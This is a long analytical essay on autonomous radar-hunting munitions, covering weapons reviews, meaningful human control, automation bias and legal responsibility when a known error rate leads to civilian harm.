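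The theory therefore doesn't require anyone to be able to explain a neural network's internal calculations. Thorough tests in the desert could give the crew enough understanding to launch there. To launch in the town, they would also need to know which kinds of civilian transmitter confuse the network, and where those transmitters are.

Kwik and Van Engers also point out that a state has to stop violations from recurring, so after a wrongful strike it needs to find the cause and correct it in every munition with the same software. If the munition destroys itself and leaves no record, investigators may be unable to find the cause. A fully opaque munition could therefore cause legal problems even in the desert, where its low error rate would satisfy the other three theories. Schuller, by contrast, is more concerned with the outcome than with how a system reaches it.

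### Approval for stated conditions

Under Article 36, a state must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". A state reviewing the munition can therefore approve it for deserts and reject it for towns. According to the ICRC's commentary, states should judge a weapon by its expected normal use and do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

Kwik and Van Engers recommend turning test results into instructions on when commanders may not use a weapon. Commanders can follow a clear instruction in the field more easily than they can interpret a test report. Kwik and Van Engers cite research attributing the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 partly to a failure to look for weaknesses during design, which left operators unaware of them.

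Suppose reviewers require a 95% chance, or odds of 19 to 1, that a match comes from a military radar. This figure is only an illustration, since the protocol contains no such number. A match multiplies the odds that an object is a military radar by 95, so the odds before the match must be at least 1 to 5. Reviewers could therefore approve the munition only for areas with at most five other transmitters for each military radar. The desert, with two per radar, meets this limit, but the town, with 200, does not.

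The commander would need an up-to-date survey to apply this condition. If four of the five desert radars switched off, there would be ten other transmitters for the one radar still on, and the probability would fall to about 90%. Reviewers might therefore require a same-day survey, a one-hour search and a particular software version. Commanders who launch outside these conditions can no longer rely on the approval. Meeting the conditions is not enough either, because a commander may know of a danger in the area that the reviewers never considered.

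The protocol does not specify when an update requires a new review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after approval, but taken literally, this advice would cover even a trivial software correction. A more practical test is whether the change could undermine the evidence for the approval. A longer-lasting battery might undermine it if the munition could then search for two hours instead of one. Adding a new radar to the signal library certainly could, because testers would not yet know which civilian transmitters resemble that radar.

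Retraining should normally lead to a new review even if average accuracy improves, because it can worsen recognition of some objects, as it did in Shaya's experiment. Reviewers should therefore ask for separate results on the objects the munition must not strike. An army may also need a new review when the software hasn't changed, for example if it wants to use the munition where civilian airports operate former military radars.

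A weapon that learns in the field is a harder case, since each flight could change the software that reviewers approved. Kwik and Van Engers suggest that states may have to freeze the algorithm after development, which would make the weapon somewhat less versatile. Otherwise, reviewers would need evidence that nothing the weapon might learn would take it outside the approved conditions, and tests of its current version could not provide that.

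## Does knowing the odds of error amount to human control?

A commander can follow every condition of the munition's approval and still not know which radar it will strike. Many states and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with moving this phrase to the centre of the debate, but people disagree about what such control requires. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, starts from two cases that clearly fall short. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation. A commander who understands the munition's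 test results but cannot choose its target is somewhere in between.

### Foresight and influence

People often control things by anticipating what they will do. A driver who knows roughly how far a car will slide on ice can slow down early enough, even without being able to steer the skid precisely. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) treats predictability and reliability as means of connecting a person's intent to the outcome of an attack. A crew that is nearly sure its munition will strike a military radar can use it to destroy one, but launching it is closer to a gamble if the crew has little idea what it will strike.

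Being able to predict an outcome does not always mean being able to influence it. An actuary may accurately predict next year's road deaths without being able to prevent any particular crash. Similarly, a commander may know that one attack in a thousand will hit a civilian transmitter without knowing beforehand which one, and so cannot cancel only that attack.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's account of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, helps reconcile these arguments. On this account, a commander controls an outcome if giving some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and withholding that order would prevent it in all of them. The commander therefore controls whether civilians near the munition face a one-in-a-thousand risk, because launching always creates the risk and not launching always prevents it. But the commander doesn't fully control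 whether a civilian transmitter is hit, because giving the order leads to a hit only on some occasions, although withholding it always prevents one.

Knowing the odds of error therefore lets a commander control how much risk to impose, but not who suffers the harm. This is a real form of control, and gunners have no more control than this over the scatter of their shells. But it is incomplete, because the odds must be right for the situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders need to be confident that the battlefield matches their picture of it in every relevant respect, and that this confidence should fall when the surroundings are cluttered or change quickly.

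One of their examples also shows what an error rate can leave out. After the munition is launched, the enemy may move a mobile radar from an uninhabited area to one near a school or hospital. If the munition then attacks the radar, it has recognised its target correctly, and testers would count the attack as a success, even though the commander might well have called it off.

### What theories of control add

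In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of attack.

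When the radar is beside the school, the munition fails the tracking condition, because it will dive whether or not children are there, even though their presence is a strong reason for the commander to hold back. Reducing its recognition errors from 1% to 0.1% would not change this. The philosophers apply their conditions to people and procedures as well as to machines, so the commander could avoid the problem by choosing an area where a radar cannot come near a school during the search.

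A stated error rate is more useful for tracing, because it lets the person who authorises a launch know what risk they are accepting. It may not be enough if only the engineers understand the error rate and only the officers know the area, because then nobody may understand the risk of that particular launch.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must play three roles. The "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. The "accountability attractor" meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon does something unlawful. The "moral agency enactor" makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, rather than leaving them to a machine.

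The error rate does little for the first role because it doesn't prevent individual mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still make mistakes that a soldier would easily catch. Their examples come from deliberate attempts to fool image-recognition systems, which mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The error rate helps more with the second role because it is evidence of what the commander knew.

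The third role does not depend on accuracy. The ICRC makes the same point about a weapon that attacks enemy fighters very predictably. A soldier who sees a lawful target can still decide not to shoot, but the weapon attacks whenever something matches its target description. The usual reply is that results matter more than process, so a weapon that kills fewer civilians is better whoever makes the decision. The ICRC considers claims of reduced risk contentious without supporting evidence, but better evidence would not settle the disagreement, because someone who thinks a person must decide each killing would still object to an accurate weapon.

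Amoroso and Tamburrini turn the three roles into rules about how closely a person must be involved. States would have to agree on every exception to the default.

| Human involvement | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target, possibly from a program's suggestions | Everywhere, as the default |
| A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning, or areas without civilians, such as some deserts and high seas |
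| A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Only defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Only within such tight limits of space and time that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a person |

The radar-hunting munition would probably need a person's approval for each attack, even in the desert. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a reason for closer control, and they do not think limits on area and time are usually enough by themselves. They apply this view even to Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets in a "kill box" chosen by its operator. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator has to believe that targets are already there. They consider Brimstone a borderline case, but still think that the missile, rather than the operator, in effect chooses the target.

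An earlier version of Brimstone worked only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force asked for a version with laser guidance so that a person could select the target. The request shows that the Royal Air Force was unwilling to rely on a search area alone in that war. It is weaker evidence that such a weapon always lacks meaningful control, because rules of engagement vary with the place and purpose of a campaign.

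### Measuring the human share

Requiring a person's approval may achieve little if that person almost always agrees with the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Their measure concerns causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens, rather than blame. In a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, the operator's share is:

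Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the classification. If the classification always determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the operator's share is 0%. If the outcome does not depend on the classification, the share is 100%.

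Suppose the munition labels half the signals it receives as military radars and sends every signal to an operator, who overrules 10% of its answers in each direction. The operator then orders an attack on half the signals, so H(Z) is one bit. Once we know the munition's answer, there is a 90% chance that the operator agreed with it and a 10% chance that the operator did not:

H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

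The operator's share is therefore about 47%. An operator who overrules only 1% of the answers has a share of about 8%.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how much a perfectly rational operator would rely on the machine. The result depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each distinguish targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The share is higher if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are, because the operator then has a reason to ignore some good recommendations.

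In the model, therefore, as the munition's classifier improves, a commander can predict the results more confidently, but an operator with the same abilities contributes less to them. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

But a high share doesn't necessarily mean good control. An operator who ignored the munition and decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. If the operator instead always did the opposite of what the munition recommended, the score would be 0%, because the recommendation would still determine the outcome. The measure also doesn't distinguish important interventions from trivial ones. The operator with an 8% share might overrule the munition only when it is about to attack a hospital, which is what a fail-safe actor should do.

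Douer and Meyer's weapon example begins after the weapon has found an object, so it doesn't count a commander's earlier decision to move the search from a town to a desert, although that decision may save more people than any later veto. Their model also assumes stable, known probabilities, which are hard to obtain in war. The model is most useful as a warning about operators who approve everything.

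### How limits on use replace knowledge of the machine

A commander who cannot choose the target can still choose how many objects the weapon might wrongly attack. Suppose the crew launches enough munitions to attack every match, and they assess each object once. The expected number of wrongful attacks is:

confusable objects per square kilometre × area × false-alarm rate

Confusable objects are those the munitions should spare but might mistake for targets, and the false-alarm rate is the share of these objects that the munitions wrongly attack. With two confusable objects per square kilometre and a false-alarm rate of 1%, searching 50 square kilometres leads to an average of one wrongful attack, while searching five square kilometres leads to an average of 0.1.

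Reducing the area by 90% changes this number as much as reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. The manufacturer would need about ten times as many error-free trials to demonstrate the lower rate, whereas the crew only has to draw a smaller boundary, provided that the munitions stay inside it.

The smaller area also limits the harm if the false-alarm rate was underestimated. If the rate in the field is 5%, the small search leads to 0.5 wrongful attacks on average, still fewer than the large search at the tested rate. Even if nobody knows the rate, the weapon can reach only ten confusable objects. However, the crew has to know the area well, because if it contains 20 confusable objects per square kilometre rather than two, the expected number of wrongful attacks at the tested rate is back to 1.0.

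A smaller area also reduces the military benefit. If enemy radars are spread evenly, the munitions will find only a tenth as many, and the share of attacks that are wrongful will stay the same because the base rate has not changed. That share falls only if the crew knows roughly where the radars are and draws the boundary around them.

Dividing a large search into small ones also helps little if nobody checks anything in between. Ten searches of different five-square-kilometre areas expose as many objects as one search of 50, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is again 1.0. Separate launches do, however, let the commander inspect the results, update the survey and stop if something has gone wrong. Roff and Moyes would require a new human order before an autonomous weapon moves from one attack to the next. They acknowledge that the law does not define how large an area or how long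 a period a single "attack" may cover, and they worry that autonomous weapons will encourage militaries to interpret the term more broadly.

Search time matters because the objects in an area change. Suppose one new confusable object per square kilometre arrives every hour. In the small area, the munitions would assess 15 such objects in a one-hour search and 55 in a nine-hour search, the maximum that Amoroso and Tamburrini give for the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy. The expected number of wrongful attacks would rise from 0.15 to 0.55. Repeated passes over the same objects could raise it further if electrical noise gives each pass another chance of a false match. The ICRC similarly contrasts a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering.

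The type of target can matter even more, and the ICRC calls it perhaps the most important contextual factor in its ethical assessment. A military radar sends out a fairly distinctive signal, but a person's status as a lawful target can change from one moment to the next, for example when a fighter surrenders. A weapon searching one square kilometre of a town for fighters might assess 5,000 civilians. With the same false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly attack 50 of them if it had enough ammunition.

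Some people also distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is a rough guide to how often a weapon will encounter objects it could mistake for targets. A gun that fires only at missiles approaching a ship at sea will usually encounter few. But much depends on the surroundings, since the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also defensive. The ICRC also reports the objections that a military may later use a defensive weapon offensively and that the same law applies to both kinds.

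### Supervision and automation bias

Limits fixed before launch do not change when a radar moves next to a school. The ICRC therefore sees a strong argument for constant supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon after launch. The supervisor may need a continuous picture of the situation, a two-way communication link and enough time to act. An enemy can jam the link, and constant communication may not be feasible underwater. In missile defence, the weapon may fire faster than anyone can react, so the supervisor may be able to stop it only after a first mistake.

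Even with time and a working link, supervisors may trust a machine more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility to the machine because they see it as a legitimate authority. People can also struggle when they must suddenly take over. In one of the ICRC's examples, an airline pilot had to retake control after an autopilot failed, but did not understand the situation well enough to respond correctly, and the aircraft crashed.

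An accurate classifier can make it harder for an operator to stay alert. Over the desert, about 98% of the munition's matches are correct, so an operator might reasonably get used to approving them. Over the town, errors would be frequent enough that the operator would at least remember to check.

But not all reliance on a machine is bias. The operators in Douer and Meyer's model are unbiased, but they still follow a much better classifier nearly every time because this is rational. Training people to be more sceptical would not solve the whole problem, and might make results worse. Operators contribute more when they have information the machine lacks, such as a camera image. An operator who sees only the words "military radar" and a confidence score has little basis for disagreeing.

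What happens when the operator does nothing also matters. In Douer and Meyer's model, requiring approval and allowing a veto can give the operator the same share of responsibility, because the model ignores time pressure and assumes ideal operators. Real operators get tired or distracted and may fail to respond. That failure stops an attack that needs approval, but allows one that the operator can only veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that automation bias is worse when a person can only override decisions the machine has already made. Requiring approval is therefore safer for civilians near a possible target, although the military may miss a real target if the operator fails to respond.

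### Weapons that stay partly unpredictable

Some people defend weapons whose behaviour remains partly unpredictable despite testing. Miller (2025), a philosopher, considers weapons that learn, and argues that their unpredictability reduces human control without necessarily ending it. Control is a matter of degree, so critics have to show that the remaining control is too little to be morally acceptable. Miller thinks that the answer may depend on several conditions:

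- whether the weapon can learn during a mission
- how much force it carries, how far it can travel and how good its sensor data are
- whether civilians are nearby
- what is morally at stake in the war

Miller would prohibit weapons that no human supervises, but he thinks some weapons with a human supervisor may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

The exposure calculation explains most of these conditions. Keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the number of people it might wrongly attack, and a small warhead reduces the harm from each mistake. Switching off learning keeps the tested version in use. If the area contained nobody and nothing the weapon should spare, even a high or unknown false-alarm rate would not lead to any wrongful attacks.

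Such places are rarer than they may seem. Even in Miller's example of trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago, there may still be wounded soldiers, surrendering soldiers and medical staff, whom the law also protects. A weapon that targeted vehicles there would be easier to defend than one that targeted people, if it could recognise an ambulance.

The last condition is different, and Miller himself calls it more problematic. His example is a country such as Ukraine facing a threat to its existence. A desperate situation may justify accepting less control, but it does not give a crew any more influence over what its weapon strikes.

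Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests moving most human decision-making to before deployment for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in numbers too large to supervise. Commanders would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts in simulations that slow down fast operations or speed up slow ones. They would then sign an "advance control directive" stating what the weapon may and may not do. It would cover permitted missions, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and acceptable risks, who is responsible for each function, safety procedures, and the records the weapon must keep.

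A directive for the munition might specify the desert boundary, a one-hour search and a particular software version, and require the munition to hold fire if it loses its satellite position. This has clear advantages over an error rate alone, because commanders would have to decide how to handle foreseeable problems while they had time to think, and investigators could later compare the munition's behaviour with its instructions.

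Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later cannot decide for themselves. She acknowledges a lot of evidence that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody planned for, though they have helped some patients, such as people with dementia. She replies that militaries can restrict an autonomous system to a narrower set of functions, and that the system will not change its mind about the agreement.

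The restriction helps, but the comparison has two other weaknesses. Doctors and relatives can see the patient and interpret the directive, whereas the munition's software would carry out its instructions without that judgement. Patients also accept risks to themselves, while the people most at risk from the munition have not agreed to that risk.

Directives also depend on what a weapon can detect. The munition can follow an order to stop after an hour because it has a clock, but an order to hold fire near civilians is useful only if its sensors can recognise them. In Devitt's example, a ground vehicle identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to deceive it. An order to attack only above 90% confidence would not prevent that mistake. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns, and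 a directive alone cannot make them so.

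## Who is legally responsible when a known risk of error comes true?

Suppose an improved version of the radar-hunting munition hits the wrong target in 0.1% of its attacks. A commander who has read the test report launches one under the approved conditions. It destroys a civilian radio mast and kills two technicians. A criminal court would have to establish what the commander knew and wanted. A claim against the commander's state would depend more on which rule the attack broke, because a state can break some rules without anyone meaning to.

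In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treat the two kinds of responsibility as complementary, so one strike could lead to both, only one or neither.

### What the commander had in mind

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind by how clearly a person foresaw the harm and whether they wanted or accepted it. The table applies these to the radio mast. Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks war crimes if someone commits them "wilfully". The Rome Statute is the treaty under which the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals.

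| State of mind | The commander's attitude | "Wilful" under Additional Protocol I? | Enough under Article 30 of the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the munition to hit the mast | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | Doesn't want this, but is practically certain it will happen | Yes | Yes |
| Dolus eventualis | Foresees that it may happen and accepts this | Yes, on the tribunals' reading | No, on the ICC's current reading |
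| Recklessness | Foresees the risk and takes it without good reason | Yes, on the tribunals' reading | No, on the ICC's current reading |
| Negligence | Doesn't foresee the risk, but should have | No | No |

Dolus eventualis comes from civil-law systems such as Germany's, and recklessness from common-law systems such as England's. Lawyers have long argued about how the two differ. Recklessness depends partly on whether the risk was justified. A commander who accepts a 0.1% risk to destroy a dangerous radar may therefore not be reckless, but one who accepts the same risk just to use up old stock might be.

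In the 2003 Galić judgment, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. Bo and colleagues cite later judgments to the same effect. They also cite the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, under which a person acts wilfully if they are not certain of a result but accept that it may happen. Some scholars still dispute this reading.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, traces how judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted the awareness test. In the Lubanga case in 2007, they accepted dolus eventualis, which means being aware of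 a risk and accepting it. In the Bemba case in 2009, different judges rejected dolus eventualis and required "virtual certainty". In 2014, the judges who convicted Katanga wrote that it must be nearly impossible for the person to foresee that the consequence will not occur.

According to Greipl, most scholars agree that Article 30 requires practical certainty, though some would include conscious risk-taking. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats the strict standard as the law but criticises it as increasingly unsuited to autonomous operations. Lawyers also debate whether "intentionally" in the statute's provisions on unlawful attacks sets the same standard as Article 30. On the court's current reading, the commander who launched the munition would almost certainly be acquitted, because someone who expects such attacks to go wrong once in 1,000 times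 is not virtually certain that this one will.

An unpredictable weapon could complicate even the prosecution of someone who meant to commit a crime. Greipl imagines a soldier who sends a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy, which is a war crime, but the weapon kills a different wounded enemy. English and Italian law would generally transfer the soldier's intent to the actual victim. Under the prevailing German view, the soldier attempted to kill the intended victim and negligently killed the other. Greipl thinks the German approach fits the Rome Statute better. The soldier could then face a charge of attempt, but the ICC does not punish negligence, so it would hold nobody responsible for the death.

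National law is sometimes stricter. Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and that in others a soldier who carelessly fails to check a target may face disciplinary action.

### The crime of attacking civilians

The most obvious charge after the strike on the mast would be attacking civilians or a civilian object. Under the Rome Statute, the crime is intentionally directing an attack against them, whether or not anyone dies. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must cause death or serious injury. Bo and colleagues warn that an opaque weapon may make it hard to link an attack to the resulting deaths. That link would be easy to prove for a munition that dives into a mast. Proving that the commander directed an attack against the mast would be much harder, because the commander chose only an area and a class of military objects.

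Neither treaty has a separate crime of indiscriminate attack that clearly covers a commander who does not aim at anything in particular. Neither treaty makes it a crime to neglect precautions, although prosecutors can use this as evidence that a commander intended to hit civilians. A commander who never looked at the survey of the search area may therefore have broken IHL without committing a war crime.

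In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, who also co-wrote the 2022 study, argued that a standard for this charge that includes dolus eventualis and recklessness would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an attack may kill civilians. For example, only about 32% of the original munition's matches over the town were military radars, so a commander who knew this and launched one anyway would be accepting about a 68% chance of a wrongful attack. That risk is well short of virtual certainty, but it is hard to see why a criminal court should ignore it.

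Bo also concluded that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what people know and notice. Bo and colleagues mention automation bias, complicated displays and opaque functions, any of which may keep users from becoming aware of a risk and therefore from accepting it.

A stated error rate removes some of this difficulty because it informs the commander of the risk in writing. It is less useful to a prosecutor if testers measured the rate over a desert and the commander honestly believed that it also applied to a town. Even if that mistake was careless, it would only be negligence.

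### Near certainty across 5,000 attacks

If an autonomous weapon errs in 0.1% of attacks, each crew can expect its own launch to go well. Over 5,000 independent attacks, however, the expected number of errors is five, and the chance of at least one is 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000). A general who orders the whole campaign can therefore be nearly certain that it will include a wrongful attack.

There is a reasonable case for judging the general by the campaign as a whole. The general makes one decision, and it would be odd if dividing a near-certain harm into thousands of small risks meant that the general did not know about it. Suppose the general orders four of the original munitions to attack over the town at once. Each has a 32% chance of striking a military radar, so if their errors are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one attack will be wrongful. It would seem artificial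 to treat this order as only four separate risks.

However, the Rome Statute defines the crime in terms of directing an attack against civilians. The general in the long campaign knows that about five of the 5,000 attacks will probably go wrong, but does not know which ones. Knowing that mistakes will kill people is also different from directing an attack at those people.

Judging knowledge across a whole campaign would also criminalise far too much. A general who sends human pilots on 5,000 missions can be just as certain that some of them will misidentify a target. A company that digs a long tunnel may be almost certain that somebody will die during the work, but we don't normally regard its directors as murderers if they took proper safety measures.

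The rule on disproportionate attacks does not solve the problem. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm compared with the overall military advantage. Anyone who adds up the harm across a campaign should also add up the advantage. If five of 5,000 strikes wrongly killed two people each, a court would have to weigh ten deaths against 4,995 successful attacks on enemy air defences, and would be unlikely to find the harm clearly excessive.

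Knowing that a small error rate will produce some mistakes over a campaign should therefore not be enough to meet a test written for a single act. The answer changes if the commander can tell which attacks are likely to go wrong. Suppose the munition errs in 0.1% of attacks because it nearly always attacks one model of airport radar, which it encounters once in every thousand flights. A commander who knows this and launches near such an airport may be virtually certain of hitting its radar, despite the low average error rate.

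The 99.3% figure also depends on the errors being independent. The weather fault described earlier causes errors in 10% of attacks, but only on one day in a hundred, so an army that makes 50 attacks a day for 100 days has only about a 63% chance of at least one error. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that this is not virtual certainty, even over the whole campaign.

### Why better tests can help either side

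A test record with no errors is poor evidence that anyone knew errors would happen, because even a very long one is compatible with an error rate of zero. To show that the general was nearly certain an error would happen, a prosecutor needs a lower bound on the error rate, and only trials that produced errors can put that bound above zero.

The table compares two test records with the same observed error rate. The bounds are at 95% confidence, and the last column assumes that attacks are independent.

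| Test record | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of at least one error in 5,000 attacks, at the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 3,000 trials | 0.027% | 0.26% | 74% |
| 30 errors in 30,000 trials | 0.072% | 0.14% | 97% |

The larger test helps the defence because the lower ceiling on the error rate is better evidence that using the munition was reasonable. It also helps the prosecution, because the general can no longer plausibly say that the errors in testing might have been bad luck.

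The conditions attached to a weapon's approval work similarly. Bo and colleagues explain that a legal review's findings can go into the weapon's manual, and that using the weapon outside the authorised circumstances can then be evidence of knowledge or intent. A commander who follows the manual can usually assume that the engineers and reviewers did their work in good faith.

Test results can prove that a commander knew the risk of error, so a commander who fears prosecution has some reason not to read them closely. But targeting law requires commanders to make reasonable use of available information, so a commander who deliberately avoids the results may put their state in breach of that law, even if not knowing them makes the commander harder to convict of a crime.

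### Commanders and the crimes of others

A military commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, a doctrine known as command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers commanders who "should have known" about the crimes, so negligence can lead to a conviction. According to the legal blog Rethinking SLIC, the ICC interprets this as requiring commanders to actively find out what their troops are doing, regardless of what information is available. The commander must also have had effective control over the troops and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures.

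This lower standard of knowledge seems well suited to errors that commanders could have foreseen, but the doctrine requires that somebody else commit a crime. The munition cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge. Comparing the weapon to a subordinate, as some lawyers do, doesn't help much, because nobody can punish a munition and the GGE has agreed that states should not treat such weapons as if they were human.

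Command responsibility therefore mainly applies when a person uses the weapon criminally. If a crew deliberately launches munitions at a hospital's transmitter and its commander ignores reports of this, the commander may be guilty. Bo and colleagues also report the view that a commander would be negligent to skip an available software update that would make a weapon more accurate. But that negligence would not be enough for a conviction under Article 28 unless a subordinate had committed a crime.

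A person who launches a munition is using a weapon, just as a person who fires a rifle is, so a court can examine that person's intent without finding any in the munition. Rethinking SLIC argues that if a weapon decides for itself to strike civilians, nobody can assign the direct commission of the crime to a human, but this treats the weapon too much like a soldier. The obstacle in the radio mast case is instead that the commander did not have the required state of mind.

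The legal position is different for a supervisor who can stop the attack. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who recognises the bus in time, has a working link to the weapon and does nothing can be practically certain of the result, so the state of mind may be easy to prove. The remaining question is whether failing to act counts as committing the crime.

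Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that lawyers generally treat an omission as equivalent to an act only for crimes that require a result, such as a death. The relevant crimes in Additional Protocol I require a result, but those in the Rome Statute do not. States negotiating the Rome Statute also failed to agree on a general rule on omissions. A national court applying the protocol's version of the crime might therefore convict the supervisor more easily than the ICC could.

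### Developers and reviewers

Engineers determine much of what the munition will attack long before anyone launches it. The most likely charge against an engineer is aiding and abetting, which under the Rome Statute includes providing the means for a crime, but only if the engineer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" that crime. An engineer who knows that the munition errs in 0.1% of attacks, and is trying to lower that rate, has no such purpose. The engineer also cannot have aided a crime if the commander committed none.

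Timing is another difficulty, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict and the engineer may have finished the software years before one began. Bo and colleagues think this connection could be easier to prove if developers update the weapon during the war. They add that many people in different organisations may have contributed to the software, so investigators may struggle to identify who was responsible for a particular fault.

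A legal reviewer who approves the original munition for use in towns despite the 32% figure would be hard to convict for similar reasons. Even if the reviewer did the job very badly, an ICC prosecutor would have to show that the reviewer wanted to help someone commit a crime. But if the reviewer's state has joined Additional Protocol I, the state may have breached its duty to review new weapons properly.

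### When the state is responsible

A state is legally responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. These conditions come from articles adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, and most lawyers regard them as reflecting customary law. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so a launch by the army is almost certainly the state's act. A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

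The articles do not require anyone to be at fault, but the rule that the state allegedly broke may. This makes the strike on the radio mast a difficult case. The rule of distinction forbids making civilians or civilian objects "the object of attack". Bo and colleagues report that some scholars think this covers only deliberate attacks, so an honest mistake would not breach it. Reckless attacks could still breach the separate rule against indiscriminate attacks. The rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what the attacker expected and what care was feasible, so a careful state may not have broken them either.

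States disagree about malfunctions. The United States has argued that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, "including due to malfunction". The two positions may overlap, because Switzerland's statement refers to unlawful acts and the dispute is partly over which malfunctions make an attack unlawful.

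If the rule of distinction prohibits honest mistakes, a state that plans 5,000 attacks with a 0.1% error rate should expect to breach the rule about five times. If the rule permits reasonable mistakes, the low error rate is evidence that no breach occurred. The precautions rule may offer a middle course because it requires constant care throughout military operations, not only during each attack. A state that learns of three similar errors and leaves the software unchanged could therefore be in breach even if each launch seemed reasonable to its crew.

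The gap between what the crew and the general know also matters less for a state's responsibility than for an individual's. A prosecutor has to prove that one person had the required knowledge, but a state acts through many people. If the testers knew of a fault and the crews didn't, the state may have breached its duty to take precautions by failing to warn the crews, even if nobody in the army knew enough to commit a crime.

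A responsible state must stop any continuing breach, offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. In practice, somebody has to bring a claim, usually another state that has been injured, so the technicians' families may depend on their own government to act for them. Some militaries make voluntary payments to victims without having to admit a breach.

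States must also investigate suspected war crimes and prosecute or extradite the suspects. They must suppress other breaches of IHL, for example through discipline or new regulations. IHL does not specify how to investigate. Bo and colleagues describe several kinds of investigation, from routine checks after each strike to criminal inquiries. Critics say that militaries often treat each incident separately and miss patterns. That would be a serious weakness in a campaign with five errors in 5,000 attacks, since each error might look like an isolated accident unless someone compared them.

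### The accountability gap and war torts

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that nobody would adequately answer for unlawful killings by fully autonomous weapons. The weapon has no criminal intent, and punishment would not deter it. Its operator usually has no criminal intent either, and command responsibility fails if nobody has committed the underlying crime. Lawsuits would be difficult because the law often protects armed forces and their contractors, and victims may live far from the courts. The two organisations concluded that states should ban such weapons.

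Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, states that if an algorithm, or a person relying on one, carries out the conduct, no human has the state of mind that the crime requires. This claim is too broad, because a commander who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians has the required intent. It is much more convincing for mistakes that nobody wanted.

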